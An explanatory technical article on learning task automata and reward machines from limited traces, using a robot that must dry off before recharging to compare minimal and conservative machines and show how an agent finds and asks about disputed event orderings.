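# Asking a person when learned task automata disagree about an unseen order of events

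## What is a task automaton, and why do many of them fit the same experience?

A task automaton is a small state machine that reads a sequence of events, accepts it if it counts as doing the task properly, and rejects it otherwise. Researchers in robotics and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward) use them for tasks whose success depends on order, which can't be judged from the final situation alone. For example, a robot standing at a charger may have done well or badly, depending on whether it dried itself first. Engineers can write the machines by hand, but this is laborious and error-prone, so since about 2019 a good deal of research has gone into learning them from an agent's experience.

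The agent's experience is always finite, though, so many automata fit it. Two of them can match everything the agent has seen but disagree about an order of events it hasn't seen yet. The agent can then guess, hold back, or ask someone.

### Events, traces and machines

An event is something the agent can detect and name. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small simulated office in which the events include picking up coffee, reaching the office and breaking a decoration. A labelling function takes each move the agent makes and returns the set of events that occurred.

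A trace is the sequence of events in one episode, without the positions and movements that produced them. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that steps onto the coffee machine, bumps into a wall, turns back and walks down to the office. Its trace is nothing, coffee, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. The examples below drop the empty steps and allow only one event at a time. They also assume a perfect event detector, which real robots lack. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, warn that detection errors lead an agent to learn the wrong machine.

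The standard form of a task automaton is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has five parts:

- a finite set of states, Q
- a finite alphabet of events, Σ
- a transition function, δ, which gives the next state for every state and event
- an initial state, q₀
- a set of accepting states, F, drawn from Q

A DFA starts in q₀, follows δ once per event, and accepts the trace if the run ends in a state in F. The current state is the machine's only memory, so if two histories lead to the same state, any further sequence of events has the same outcome after both.

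A reward machine has the same structure as a task automaton, but it puts a number on each transition instead of giving one verdict at the end. In the coffee task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the machine moves to a second state when the agent picks up coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office with every decoration intact. The reward for reaching the office depends on what happened earlier, which ordinary reinforcement learning handles badly. If the agent tracks the machine's state along with its own position, it has all it needs to predict the reward. A task automaton corresponds to the simple case in which the reward is 1 on entering an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

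### A robot, some water and a charger

*L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot on an eight-by-eight grid with lava, water, drying tiles and chargers. Its instructor tells it to avoid the lava and reach a charger, but forgets to mention that a wet robot must dry off before recharging.

A simpler version without the lava is enough. The robot can enter water (w), use a dryer (d) and recharge (r), and an episode ends at the first r. Of the robot's five labelled traces, r and wdr completed the task, while w, wd and the empty trace did not. The intended rule is still that a wet robot must dry off before recharging, but the robot does not know it.

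The three negative traces record unfinished attempts, not failed ones. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sort traces into goal traces, dead-end traces (the episode ended in failure) and incomplete traces. They require a machine to accept the first kind, reject the second and do neither for the third. A machine that can only accept or reject has to reject both dead-end and incomplete traces. The robot's record contains no dead-end traces, so it has no example of a recharge going wrong.

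One machine that fits has two states, *waiting*, which rejects, and *done*, which accepts. It starts in *waiting*, stays there on water and dryer, and moves to *done* on r. It therefore accepts once the robot has recharged, whatever happened earlier.

Another has three states, *dry*, *wet* and *done*. It starts in *dry*, and only *done* accepts. Water moves it from *dry* to *wet*, the dryer moves it from *wet* back to *dry*, and r moves it from *dry* to *done*. Any other event leaves the state unchanged, so a recharge while wet leaves the machine in *wet*, and since the episode ends there, the trace fails. (If episodes continued past the first r, the robot could recharge wet, dry off and recharge again to earn acceptance. Ruling that out would take a fourth state for permanent failure.)

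| Trace | What the robot knows | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | not completed | waiting: reject | dry: reject |
| w | not completed | waiting, waiting: reject | dry, wet: reject |
| wd | not completed | waiting, waiting, waiting: reject | dry, wet, dry: reject |
| r | succeeded | waiting, done: accept | dry, done: accept |
| wdr | succeeded | waiting, waiting, waiting, done: accept | dry, wet, dry, done: accept |
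| wr | never seen | waiting, waiting, done: **accept** | dry, wet, wet: **reject** |

Both machines classify all five labelled traces correctly, but they classify wr differently. They also differ on every other trace in which water is the last event before the charger, such as dwr, wwr and wdwr.

### Why the data do not pick one

An automaton A is consistent with the data if it accepts every positive trace and rejects every negative one. In symbols, P ⊆ L(A) and N ∩ L(A) = ∅, where P is the set of positive traces, N is the set of negative traces, and L(A) is the set of traces that A accepts. The version space is the set of all consistent automata in the class the learner considers. A disputed ordering is an unseen trace that one automaton in the version space accepts and another rejects.

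How much the fitting automata disagree depends heavily on which class of machines the robot considers. Suppose it considers only machines with at most two states. A one-state machine accepts everything or rejects everything, so the machine needs both states. The start state must reject, because the empty trace is not a success. Since r succeeded, r must lead to the other state, and that state must accept. Since w and wd did not complete the task, w and d must both lead back to the start. The five traces therefore fix every transition except those after r, which no episode reaches. Every two-state machine that fits them wrongly accepts wr, because w leads back to the start and r then leads to the accepting state.

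If three states are allowed, the version space includes the intended machine, so its members disagree about wr. The class is still finite, since there are 157,464 ways to fill in the transitions and accepting states of a three-state machine over three events with a fixed start. Most of these machines are inconsistent with the data or duplicate one another.

With no limit on states, the version space is infinite. For example, the rule "recharge, having entered water at most n times" fits all five traces for every n from 1 upward, and a finite automaton can count up to any fixed n. More generally, if we reverse any consistent automaton's verdict on any one unseen trace, some finite automaton computes the altered set of verdicts and still fits the data. So without a restriction on the class of automata, consistent automata disagree about every unseen trace, even after a million labelled traces.

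Xu and Guan (2026) prove in *SILICA* that if the surviving hypotheses disagree on a query, no learner that sees only the evidence and the hypothesis class can guarantee the correct answer. They work with small artificial languages, but the proof does not depend on any property specific to language. Suppose a lenient owner wants the robot charged and does not care how, while a strict owner insists on drying. Both would have labelled the five traces identically, so the robot reaches the same verdict on wr for both, and that verdict is wrong for one of them. Choosing at random does not help, because a robot that accepts wr with probability p errs with probability p for the strict owner and 1 − p for the lenient one, and the larger of these is at least one half.

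This result is about guarantees, and a robot can still guess well without one. A robot that knew most owners were strict could reject wr and usually be right, but its success would depend on knowledge that isn't in the five traces. The usual tie-breaking rules also rely on something outside the traces. They prefer either the machine with the fewest states or one that accepts little beyond what has succeeded.

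Some disagreements do no harm. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that several reward machines can encode the same reward function and differ only on sequences the environment does not permit. If every path from the water to the charger ran through the dryer, wr could never happen and the robot could keep either machine. The difference would matter if someone moved the charger and made wr possible.

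A bound on the number of states can make the problem finite. According to *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023), Moore showed that a learner can never establish a correct DFA in finite time by asking about individual traces, and Angluin later showed that it can if it knows how many states the smallest correct DFA has. The number of questions may then grow exponentially with the number of states. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) obtain a similar result for a learner that sees an expert's behaviour but no rewards. Given a bound on states and the expert's policy to a sufficient finite depth, their algorithm narrows the reward machine down to a class of machines that would all produce the same behaviour. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) consider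 a harder version in which the learner must also work out what the events are. They prove that a depth equal to the number of environment states times the square of the bound is enough. For an eight-by-eight grid and three machine states, this means histories of up to 576 steps.

### Finding a smallest machine

Even finding a consistent automaton with as few states as possible is computationally hard. The decision problem is whether, for a given number k, some DFA with at most k states fits all the given positive and negative traces. The usual citation for its NP-hardness is E. Mark Gold's 1978 paper. NP-hard means, roughly, that the running time of every known method grows extremely fast in the worst case. In *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) report that Gold's proof concerned Mealy machines, which put their outputs on transitions,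 and that two published adaptations to DFAs contained errors. They give a correct proof that holds even with only two kinds of event.

Two histories conflict if the same continuation succeeded after one and failed after the other, and conflicting histories need different states. Assigning states to histories is therefore much like graph colouring, which gives linked points in a network different colours while using as few colours as possible. In the robot's data, "nothing has happened yet" and "the robot has entered water" do not conflict, so they may share a state, and in the two-state machine they do. A single label of "failed" on wr would make them conflict, because r succeeded from the start, and the learner would then need a third state.

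*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes...* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that the problem remains hard when the data consist of one run with a verdict after every step, which is close to what an agent records in a single long episode. The result also covers Mealy machines, which include reward machines. For general samples, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a DFA whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest DFA's size.

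These are worst cases. Xu, Gavran and colleagues describe the common practical approach, which is to ask a logic solver whether a consistent machine with k states exists, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first k for which one does. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues consider such solvers efficient in practice, while Xu, Gavran and colleagues find that they do not scale to large problems. For the robot, the search ends almost at once, at k = 2, and returns the machine that lets it recharge while wet.

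### Where labels come from, and how to ask for one

In much of this literature, the environment supplies the labels. In the work of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, agents receive one signal when an episode ends and another that shows whether they reached the goal. Xu, Gavran and colleagues use rewards as labels. Their agent acts on its current machine, stores any trace whose rewards contradict it, and infers a new machine that is as small as the stored traces allow.

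People are another possible source, though experiments often replace them with programs. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023) presents a method in which a user labels examples as good or bad and compares pairs of them. In its experiments, a simulated oracle with a randomly generated preference order provided the answers. In the *L*LM* experiments, a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, answered the questions.

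Demonstrations give weaker evidence than labels. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) defines a demonstration as an unlabelled path that is biased towards acceptance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add that a demonstration may fail because the demonstrator slipped or had not finished. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) turns demonstrations into conjectured labels by looking for a path whose relabelling would make the expert's behaviour less surprising. If wind pushes the expert into the water and the expert then detours to a dryer on the way to the charger, the detour makes sense once wr, going from water straight to the charger, counts as a failure. The *L*LM* example obtains its negative label for wr, which the five traces lack, in this way.

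An agent can also ask questions. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied several kinds, two of which recur in work on automata. A membership query presents one trace and asks whether it counts as doing the task properly. The useful one for the robot is "may I go into the water and then straight to the charger?" A yes eliminates the three-state machine and a no eliminates the two-state machine. Asking about wwdr would not help, because the two machines agree on it. An equivalence query presents a whole automaton and asks whether it is right. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, a trace the automaton gets wrong. If the robot presented the two-state machine, the strict owner could answer with wr. The robot would then not have to find the disputed ordering itself, but the owner would have to examine a state diagram and notice what is missing. Vazquez-Chanlatte and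 colleagues observe that in practice there is often nobody to answer equivalence queries, so learners approximate them by testing random traces or by asking about traces on which the remaining candidates disagree.

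## What makes a conservative machine and a minimal machine act differently?

A minimal machine usually accepts an unseen order of events unless the evidence rules it out, while a conservative machine rejects one unless the evidence supports it. Since the robot's five traces leave most orders unseen, the two machines disagree often.

"Conservative machine" is a descriptive label rather than an established term, and related work uses similar words differently. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) looks for "language-minimal" automata, meaning that no other permitted machine accepts a strict subset of the traces they accept. Language-minimal machines therefore accept few traces, while minimal machines have few states, and these aims often conflict. The Alignment Forum entry *conservative concept* uses "conservative" for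 a boundary that includes as few cases as possible. If someone confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, "all odd numbers" is simple, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is simple and fairly conservative, and a list of those four numbers is conservative but not simple.

### Building both machines

The automaton that corresponds to the bare list is the prefix-tree acceptor, which accepts exactly the successful traces seen so far, here r and wdr. The robot builds it by drawing each success as a path from a common root. The trace r gives a one-step path, and wdr gives a three-step path through nodes for w and wd. The tree has five nodes including the root, and only the two at the ends of the paths accept. Any event without a branch leads to a sixth state, which rejects and has no exit.

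The minimal machine has two states and accepts any mix of water and dryer followed by a recharge. The robot can get it from the tree by merging the root, w and wd into one *waiting* state and the two path ends into one *done* state. *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction* (Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues, 2008) uses state merging to generalise from a machine that accepts only the positive examples.

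There are fifteen orders in which the robot can recharge after at most three other events. It reaches the charger dry in eight of them and wet in seven.

| Recharges accepted | Two-state machine | Three-state machine (the intended rule) | Prefix-tree acceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, out of 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Wet, out of 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The minimal machine makes seven mistakes, each time accepting a sequence in which the robot recharges while wet. The prefix-tree acceptor makes six, all on sequences it rejects even though the robot recharges dry. One of these is wwdr, which the robot would produce by crossing two water tiles and then drying off before recharging.

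### Learning from successes alone

If the robot had recorded only its two successes, the smallest consistent machine would have a single accepting state that loops on every event. That machine accepts wr and the empty trace, so the robot could finish the task by doing nothing. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) places this machine and the one that accepts exactly the observed traces at opposite ends of a spectrum, and points out that neither gives any insight into the data.

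Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) start from a one-state model in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*. They use it to build a shield, a filter that blocks dangerous actions while an agent learns. Their model describes the environment, not the task, but the effect is similar because the shield allows every action until the agent has collected some traces.

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, ran a state-merging learner on the water-and-charger task, using five successful demonstrations from an earlier paper and no failures. A parameter controls how readily the learner merges states. At 0.4, the learned automaton required a wet robot to visit the dryer. It also required the robot to reach the charger one step after leaving the dryer, because the robot happened to do so in every demonstration that included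 the dryer. At 4, the automaton was smaller and required only that the robot reach a charger, so the drying rule was lost. Watanabe and colleagues attribute this to minimising the size of the structure, and describe the choice of parameter as an open problem.

Writing the rule down as a safety formula restored it. The formula forbids lava and forbids recharging after getting wet until the robot has visited the dryer or spent ten steps on empty ground. With this formula, the learner produced a small automaton that kept the rule even at the aggressive setting. This works well for rules that somebody has thought of, but the robot first went wrong because its instructor forgot a rule.

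Roy and colleagues, like Bordais and Neider, take a middle course that needs no such formula. They cap the number of states and then look for a language-minimal machine under the cap. Such a machine can still accept unsafe orders. With the robot's five traces, including the three negatives, and a cap of three states, one language-minimal machine rejects every wet recharge, but it also rejects dr, so a dry robot that has rolled over a drying tile may not charge. Another accepts a recharge after any even number of earlier events, including the wet recharge wwr. Neither accepts a strict subset of what the other accepts. Bordais and Neider also propose counting accepted traces up to a certain length, which is four events for a cap of three states. If we count only traces that end at the first recharge, both machines accept five, so the count doesn't separate them either.

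### Why the smallest machines all agree

With its data, the robot cannot find risky orders by collecting all the smallest consistent machines and looking for a disagreement among them.

There are 256 ways to fill in a two-state machine over three events, because it has six transitions with two possible targets each and four choices of accepting states. The five traces leave open only the three transitions out of *done*, each of which can stay in *done* or return to *waiting*, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 machines fit. All eight accept wr. They differ only in how they handle events after the first r, so some accept rr and others reject it.

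Episodes end at the first r, so a learner that compared these eight machines would find no disagreement that could occur. If it ignored the end of the episode, it might ask its owner whether recharging twice counts as doing the task, but it would never ask about wr. The machines agree because none has a spare state to record the water, so their agreement is not evidence that wr is acceptable.

Comparing any one of the eight minimal machines with the prefix-tree acceptor exposes wr. The prefix-tree acceptor rejects every unseen trace, so every unseen trace that the minimal machine accepts becomes a disputed ordering. This includes harmless orders. The two shortest disputes are dr and wr, and the traces give no way to tell which of them matters. The comparison also misses any unseen order that both machines reject but the owner would have accepted.

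The eight-machine result depends on how the robot names its events. Suppose its detector reported "recharged dry" and "recharged wet" as different events. The five traces contain no wet recharge, so that event could lead from *waiting* to either state, and each option would appear in half of the smallest machines. The intended rule would also need only two states. The robot's designer didn't choose such a detector, though someone who already suspected that wetness mattered might well do so.

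### The case for the smallest machine

The best argument for small machines is that there are few of them. If the labelled traces are a random sample of the episodes the robot will face, a machine that gives the wrong verdict on more than 10% of episodes has a chance of at most 0.9^m of fitting m traces. There are 256 two-state machines, so the chance that at least one machine this inaccurate fits is at most 256 × 0.9^m, which falls below 1% at 97 traces. For the 157,464 three-state machines, the same guarantee takes 158 traces. When a small machine fits many labelled traces, there is therefore good reason to trust it on similar episodes.

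Five traces are far too few for this guarantee. A more serious problem is that the guarantee weighs mistakes by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do. If the robot goes from water straight to the charger in one episode out of fifty, a machine that wrongly accepts wr is wrong in only 2% of episodes, so it could pass the test above and still let the robot ruin the charger.

Simplicity can also serve as a prior, which further evidence may overturn. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* gives a task a lower prior probability the longer its encoding is, and the length depends mainly on the number of transitions that change the state. Up to the first recharge, the two-state machine has one such transition and the three-state machine has three, so the prior favours the two-state machine. The search weighs this prior against how surprising the demonstrator's moves would be under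 each machine, so a long detour to the dryer can make up for the two extra transitions. This approach seems sensible, but it needs demonstrations in which the demonstrator got wet.

Preferring compact machines works when there is plenty of data. Watanabe and colleagues generated 1,000 traces from a known automaton for an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order. Their merging learner recovered the automaton's exact structure, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. The prefix-tree acceptor for the same traces would reject any successful route that wasn't among them.

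Small machines are also easier to justify in reinforcement learning, where the environment keeps supplying labels. The agents of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues learn an automaton with the fewest possible states, and relearn it whenever they meet a trace that it misclassifies. Their average reward ended up comparable to that of agents given handmade automata. This is a strong argument for starting with a small machine in simulation, where a mistake spoils one episode. A real robot, however, would have to recharge while wet at least once to learn from the environment that it shouldn't.

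### The case for the conservative machine

The argument for caution is that, with no limit on states, every unseen trace is rejected by at least one consistent automaton. So r and wdr are the only traces that every consistent automaton accepts, and the prefix-tree acceptor accepts only those two. Any machine that accepts more may accept a trace it should reject.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result in a different setting. The demonstrators pursue different unknown goals, but all keep within the same unknown limits on expected cost. The paper constructs a "conservative safe set" of policies from the demonstrations and shows that every policy in it is safe. It also shows that any policy outside the set would break some constraints that fit the demonstrations. The set is therefore the largest that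 can be guaranteed safe from those demonstrations.

However, their set is much larger than a list of past behaviour. The limits apply to average costs, so any mixture of two safe policies is also safe, and the set includes all such mixtures. Orders of events can't be mixed this way, so the robot can't average r and wdr to find out about wr. Without some extra assumption about the task, the largest set it can guarantee is the list of traces it has seen.

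Caution also looks better when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. A needless trip to the dryer wastes a little of the robot's time, whereas recharging while wet could destroy it. The *conservative concept* entry gives the example of an AI system that learns what a burrito is from five burritos and five other things. If none of the five negative examples contains botulinum toxin, the simplest boundary need not exclude it. Adding a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example may still leave ricin inside the boundary. A narrow boundary would exclude both poisons without anyone having to think of them. But a boundary that admits only the exact five burritos is useless for making a sixth, so the entry calls for a concept that is both narrow and simple.

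The prefix-tree acceptor fails that second requirement. It gives the best possible guarantee, but it would rarely let a robot do anything new.

### Where caution fails

Suppose the robot slips into the water and cannot reach a dryer. The prefix-tree acceptor and the three-state machine both reject a recharge after that, so if the robot treats rejection as a ban, it never recharges and its battery runs out. A strict owner might want this, but a lenient owner would lose a working robot unnecessarily.

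The prefix-tree acceptor can leave the robot unable to complete the task even when a dryer is close by. After ww, the acceptor is in the state with no exit, so no later event leads to acceptance. The same happens to a dry robot if the only corridor to the charger crosses a drying tile.

The robot's next action depends on how it uses the machine's output. If the machine acts as a filter, the robot stays where it is. If the machine supplies a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, every action has a value of 0 once acceptance is impossible. The robot then has no reason to prefer waiting to recharging while wet, so a machine that rejects wr may not prevent the robot from recharging while wet.

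*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect with an existing method called safe padding. Safe padding counts a state as unsafe if even one action there could lead to trouble. This often left no safe action, and the agent then explored as though it had no protection. The shield of Tappler and colleagues avoids this by blocking an action only if its chance of staying safe is well below that of the safest available action, so at least one action always remains.

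Another remedy is for the agent to ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers a set of possible worlds and maximises its expected reward in the worst of them. With enough pessimism and a suitable set of worlds, the agent avoids causing unprecedented events with high probability. But pessimism also discourages exploration, so the agent can hand control to a mentor, possibly a human. Cohen proves that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The result is theoretical and involves no experiment with people. It suggests that a cautious agent needs outside help, since its own experience will not widen what it allows itself to do.

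### When acceptance means a violation

So far, acceptance has meant that the robot did the task properly, but engineers also build automata that accept when something has gone wrong. For their safety formula, Watanabe and colleagues construct an automaton that accepts every violating trace, then swap its accepting and rejecting states to get one that accepts every safe trace.

The swap is harmless there, because the formula already settles every case. But when an automaton learned from a few traces accepts only the violations seen so far, it is the permissive choice, because it treats everything unseen as permitted. The robot has seen no violations, so its prefix-tree acceptor for violations would accept nothing, and the robot would be free to recharge wet.

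Suppose the robot recharges wet once, and someone labels wr a violation. The prefix-tree acceptor for violations then forbids wr but still allows wwr and dwr. The label forces a third state, as it would in a machine for successes, and one of the smallest machines that fit flags every wet recharge, including wwr and dwr. In this case, that machine protects the robot better than the prefix-tree acceptor, even though the acceptor looks more cautious.

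Generalising from violations can also go too far. Waga and colleagues learn a model of a system while an agent trains, and use it to block actions that could lead to trouble. They found that the standard merging algorithm, which merges states unless the data contradict the merge, often classified safe actions as unsafe early in training, when data were scarce. They changed it to merge two states only if the data contain a long enough continuation common to both. They also treated every transition the agent had never tried as safe, because nothing showed it to be dangerous. This is the opposite of how the prefix-tree acceptor treats unseen successes, and they did it because their agent had to explore to learn.

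Waga and colleagues got mostly good results with their shield. In a simulated car-racing task, it cut training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77% compared with no shield, and the final controller earned more reward. In a gridworld with two robots, it cut such episodes from about 6,996 to 5,623, but the final controller's mean reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. The researchers think the shield probably blocked some useful exploration by generalising too broadly from bad episodes.

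A cautious machine accepts or rejects an unseen order of events, depending on which stops the agent from acting on that order, so "accepts few traces" is a poor definition of caution.

### Different verdicts and different actions

Two machines can classify a trace differently and still make the robot act the same way. Suppose the robot starts dry, prefers short routes, and is three moves from the charger over dry ground. The two-state machine, the three-state machine and the prefix-tree acceptor all send it along that path. They still classify wr differently, but the robot doesn't produce that trace on this route.

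Now suppose the dry route takes six moves and a route through the water takes four, or eight if the robot dries off on the way. The robot goes through the water with the two-state machine and takes the dry route with the three-state machine, so the same disagreement about wr now changes its first move.

Accidents can also turn a difference in verdict into a difference in action. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32 at each move. A robot that makes four moves along the upper edge of a pool has about a 12% chance of being pushed in. Once the robot is wet, the two-state machine sends it to the charger and the three-state machine sends it to the dryer. The robot would still act the same under both machines if the dryer were on the shortest path to the charger.

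Shehab and colleagues formalise this distinction by calling two reward machines *policy-equivalent* in an environment if the best policies for them choose actions with the same probabilities after every possible history of positions. They define a minimal reward machine as one with the fewest states among those that are policy-equivalent. Choosing the smallest machine is safe under this definition because every candidate leads to the same behaviour in that environment. The two-state and three-state machines only fit the same five traces, which is a much weaker condition.

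*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) proves that machines which give the same rewards on average lead to the same optimal policy. Machines that give different rewards on average can also lead to the same optimal policy, as in the example of the robot with the short dry route.

How often a verdict matters also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Shehab and colleagues study policies that earn a bonus for randomness, so every action keeps some probability of being chosen. For such an agent, a different reward for wr usually shifts these probabilities well before the agent reaches the water. If a robot always takes the single best route, more disputes can leave its route unchanged.

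The robot can ignore these disagreements only in the environment it has checked. Watanabe and colleagues reused one learned automaton on several maps and with a robot that could move only diagonally, and they regard such reuse as a main advantage of learning a task instead of a policy. But if a robot reuses its automaton in another building, whether to accept wr is still unresolved, and the short route to the charger there may go through water.

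## How can the agent find an ordering on which two candidates disagree?

The agent can run both automata on the same events until one accepts and the other rejects. The events up to that point form a disputed ordering. This search is fast and always succeeds if the two automata differ. Choosing two automata worth comparing is harder, because the robot's smallest consistent automata all accept wr.

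### Running both machines in parallel

The agent searches a product automaton, in which each state is a pair (p, q) of a state p from the first machine and a state q from the second. Event a leads from (p, q) to (δ₁(p, a), δ₂(q, a)). The machines disagree at a pair if exactly one of its two states is accepting.

1. Put the pair of initial states in a queue. If exactly one of them accepts, the empty trace is disputed and the search is over.
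2. Take the pair at the front of the queue and apply each event to it.
3. For every new pair this produces, record the event and the pair it came from. If the machines disagree there, stop. Otherwise, add the new pair to the back of the queue.
4. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

This is a breadth-first search, which covers all traces of one length before any longer ones, so the first disagreement it finds is on a shortest disputed trace. The agent recovers that trace by following the records back to the start. If the queue empties before the search finds a disagreement, the machines agree on every trace and the agent has nothing to ask.

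Here is the search for the robot's two-state and three-state machines:

| Pair taken from the queue | After w | After d | After r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (waiting, dry) | (waiting, wet): new | (waiting, dry): already seen | (done, done): both accept |
| (waiting, wet) | (waiting, wet): already seen | (waiting, dry): already seen | (done, wet): **disagreement** |

The episode ends at the first recharge, so the search does not continue from (done, done). It stops after six steps. Following the records back from (done, wet) gives r and then w, so the ordering is wr.

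Each pair enters the queue at most once, and the search applies every event to it. For machines with m and n states, the search therefore takes at most m × n × |Σ| steps, where |Σ| is the number of events. The limit is 18 steps for the robot and 100,000 for two machines with a hundred states each and ten events. A computer can finish either search in a fraction of a second. Trying the traces one by one would be infeasible, since ten events can form 10²⁰ traces of length twenty.

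The agent can also continue the search and mark every disagreeing pair of states as accepting. The product automaton then accepts exactly the traces on which the candidates disagree, and the agent can sample any number of them before choosing which to ask about.

### How long the shortest dispute can be

For machines with m and n states, a shortest disputed trace never passes through the same pair of states twice, because cutting out the loop would leave a shorter trace that ends in the same pair. So it has at most mn − 1 events. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives the true limit as m + n − 2, which for two ten-state machines is 18 events instead of 99.

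The lower limit comes from the usual method for minimising automata, which sorts states into groups. The method pools the m + n states of both machines and divides them into accepting and rejecting groups. Then, in each round, it splits any group in which some event sends two members to different groups. After k rounds, two states share a group exactly when no trace of k or fewer events is accepted from one and rejected from the other.

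If a round splits no group, no later round will either. Every earlier round adds at least one group. There are two groups at the start and at most m + n in total, so at most m + n − 2 rounds can split a group. If the two initial states differ at all, they must be in different groups by then.

In the robot's case, the first sorting puts the two *done* states in one group and *waiting*, *dry* and *wet* in the other. In the first round, *wet* splits off because r leads to an accepting state from *waiting* and *dry* but not from *wet*. In the second round, *waiting* and *dry* separate because w leads from *waiting* back to *waiting* but from *dry* to *wet*. The two rounds correspond to the two events of wr, one fewer than the limit of three.

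Some pairs of automata reach the limit. *Minimal DFAs Witnessing Language Inequivalence* shows a four-state and a five-state automaton over a single event, *a*, that first disagree when *a* has occurred seven times.

The limit covers disputes in either direction, but an agent might want only traces that its permissive machine accepts and its cautious one rejects, since it might wrongly act on those. The shortest such trace can be much longer. *Length of the Shortest Word in the Intersection of Regular Languages* (2009) constructs, for any m and n, two automata whose shortest jointly accepted trace has mn − 1 events. If the accepting and rejecting states of one automaton are swapped, that trace becomes the shortest one that it rejects and the other accepts. The lower limit still holds if one machine accepts everything the other does, because every dispute is then in the same direction. For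 example, the robot's two-state machine accepts everything that the three-state machine or the prefix-tree acceptor accepts.

### Asking about wr

The robot can build the two-state machine and the prefix-tree acceptor from its five traces, but it does not start with the three-state machine. A search for a disagreement between the two machines it can build finds one of length two. This is wr if the search tries w before d, and dr if it tries d first.

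Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues shorten traces by collapsing repeats, so that water, water, charger becomes water, charger. The two machines disagree about five of the seven recharging traces of length three or less, and collapsing repeats reduces these five to three: wr, dr and dwr. This step assumes that the task never depends on a count, so it would be wrong for a robot that has to pass through the dryer twice.

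Suppose the robot asks its owner about wr. The table compares the smallest consistent machine with the prefix-tree acceptor before and after the answer.

| Trace | Before the question | If the owner rejects wr | If the owner accepts wr |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | both accept | both accept | both accept |
| wr | **disputed** | both reject | both accept |
| dr | **disputed** | **disputed** | **disputed** |
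| wdr | both accept | both accept | both accept |
| dwr | **disputed** | both reject | **disputed** |

If the owner accepts wr, the two-state machine is still the smallest that fits. The prefix-tree acceptor gains a branch for wr but still rejects dr and dwr, so the two candidates continue to disagree about those two orderings.

If the owner rejects wr, the smallest machine needs a third state. Then 486 three-state machines fit the six labels, and they do not all treat dr and dwr alike. For example, one accepts a recharge after any even number of earlier events, so it accepts dwr and rejects dr.

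The assumption about repeats, which Shehab and colleagues offer as an optional constraint, removes this ambiguity. If an event moves the machine into a state, repeating that event must leave it there. Water has to lead from the start to a new state, *wet*, and the dryer has to lead from *wet* back to the start, because wdr succeeded. The constraint then keeps the machine in *wet* on further water and at the start on further drying. The result is the intended rule, at least up to the first recharge. It rejects dwr, as the prefix-tree acceptor does, and accepts dr, which is absent from the prefix-tree acceptor.

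The owner's "no" therefore settles dwr as well, but only if repeats don't matter. If the owner then accepts dr, the remaining candidates agree on every sequence of three or fewer events. They next disagree on dwdr, and then on infinitely many longer sequences, so the robot also needs a reason to stop asking.

### Leaving out traces that cannot happen

Some disputed traces are impossible in the robot's surroundings, and asking about them wastes the owner's time. The agent can avoid this by adding the environment to the product. Each search state then consists of the robot's position and the states of the two machines. The search tries moves instead of events. Every move changes the position, but only a move onto water, a dryer or a charger also advances both machines.

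Suppose the pool lies below floor level. The robot can enter it from the floor by dropping in or by rolling down a ramp with the dryer on it, but it can leave only by the ramp. It reaches the charger from the floor. All five recorded traces are possible here, but wr and dwr are not, because a robot leaving the pool always passes the dryer.

With the two-state and three-state machines, the search reaches only four triples:

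- (floor, waiting, dry)
- (pool, waiting, wet)
- (ramp, waiting, dry)
- (charger, done, done)

The machines agree at all four, so the robot can use either one in this building. If it compares the two-state machine with the prefix-tree acceptor instead, the search finds dr, which the robot can produce by rolling onto the ramp, coming back up and recharging.

Adding the environment makes the search larger but manageable. An eight-by-eight grid has 64 positions, which gives 64 × 2 × 3 = 384 triples for these two machines. With four moves from each triple, the search takes at most 1,536 steps. Shehab and colleagues use a similar product of an environment and two reward machines to prove their bound on how much of an expert's behaviour a learner must see. In the proof, they cut out every stretch of a history that starts and ends at the same triple.

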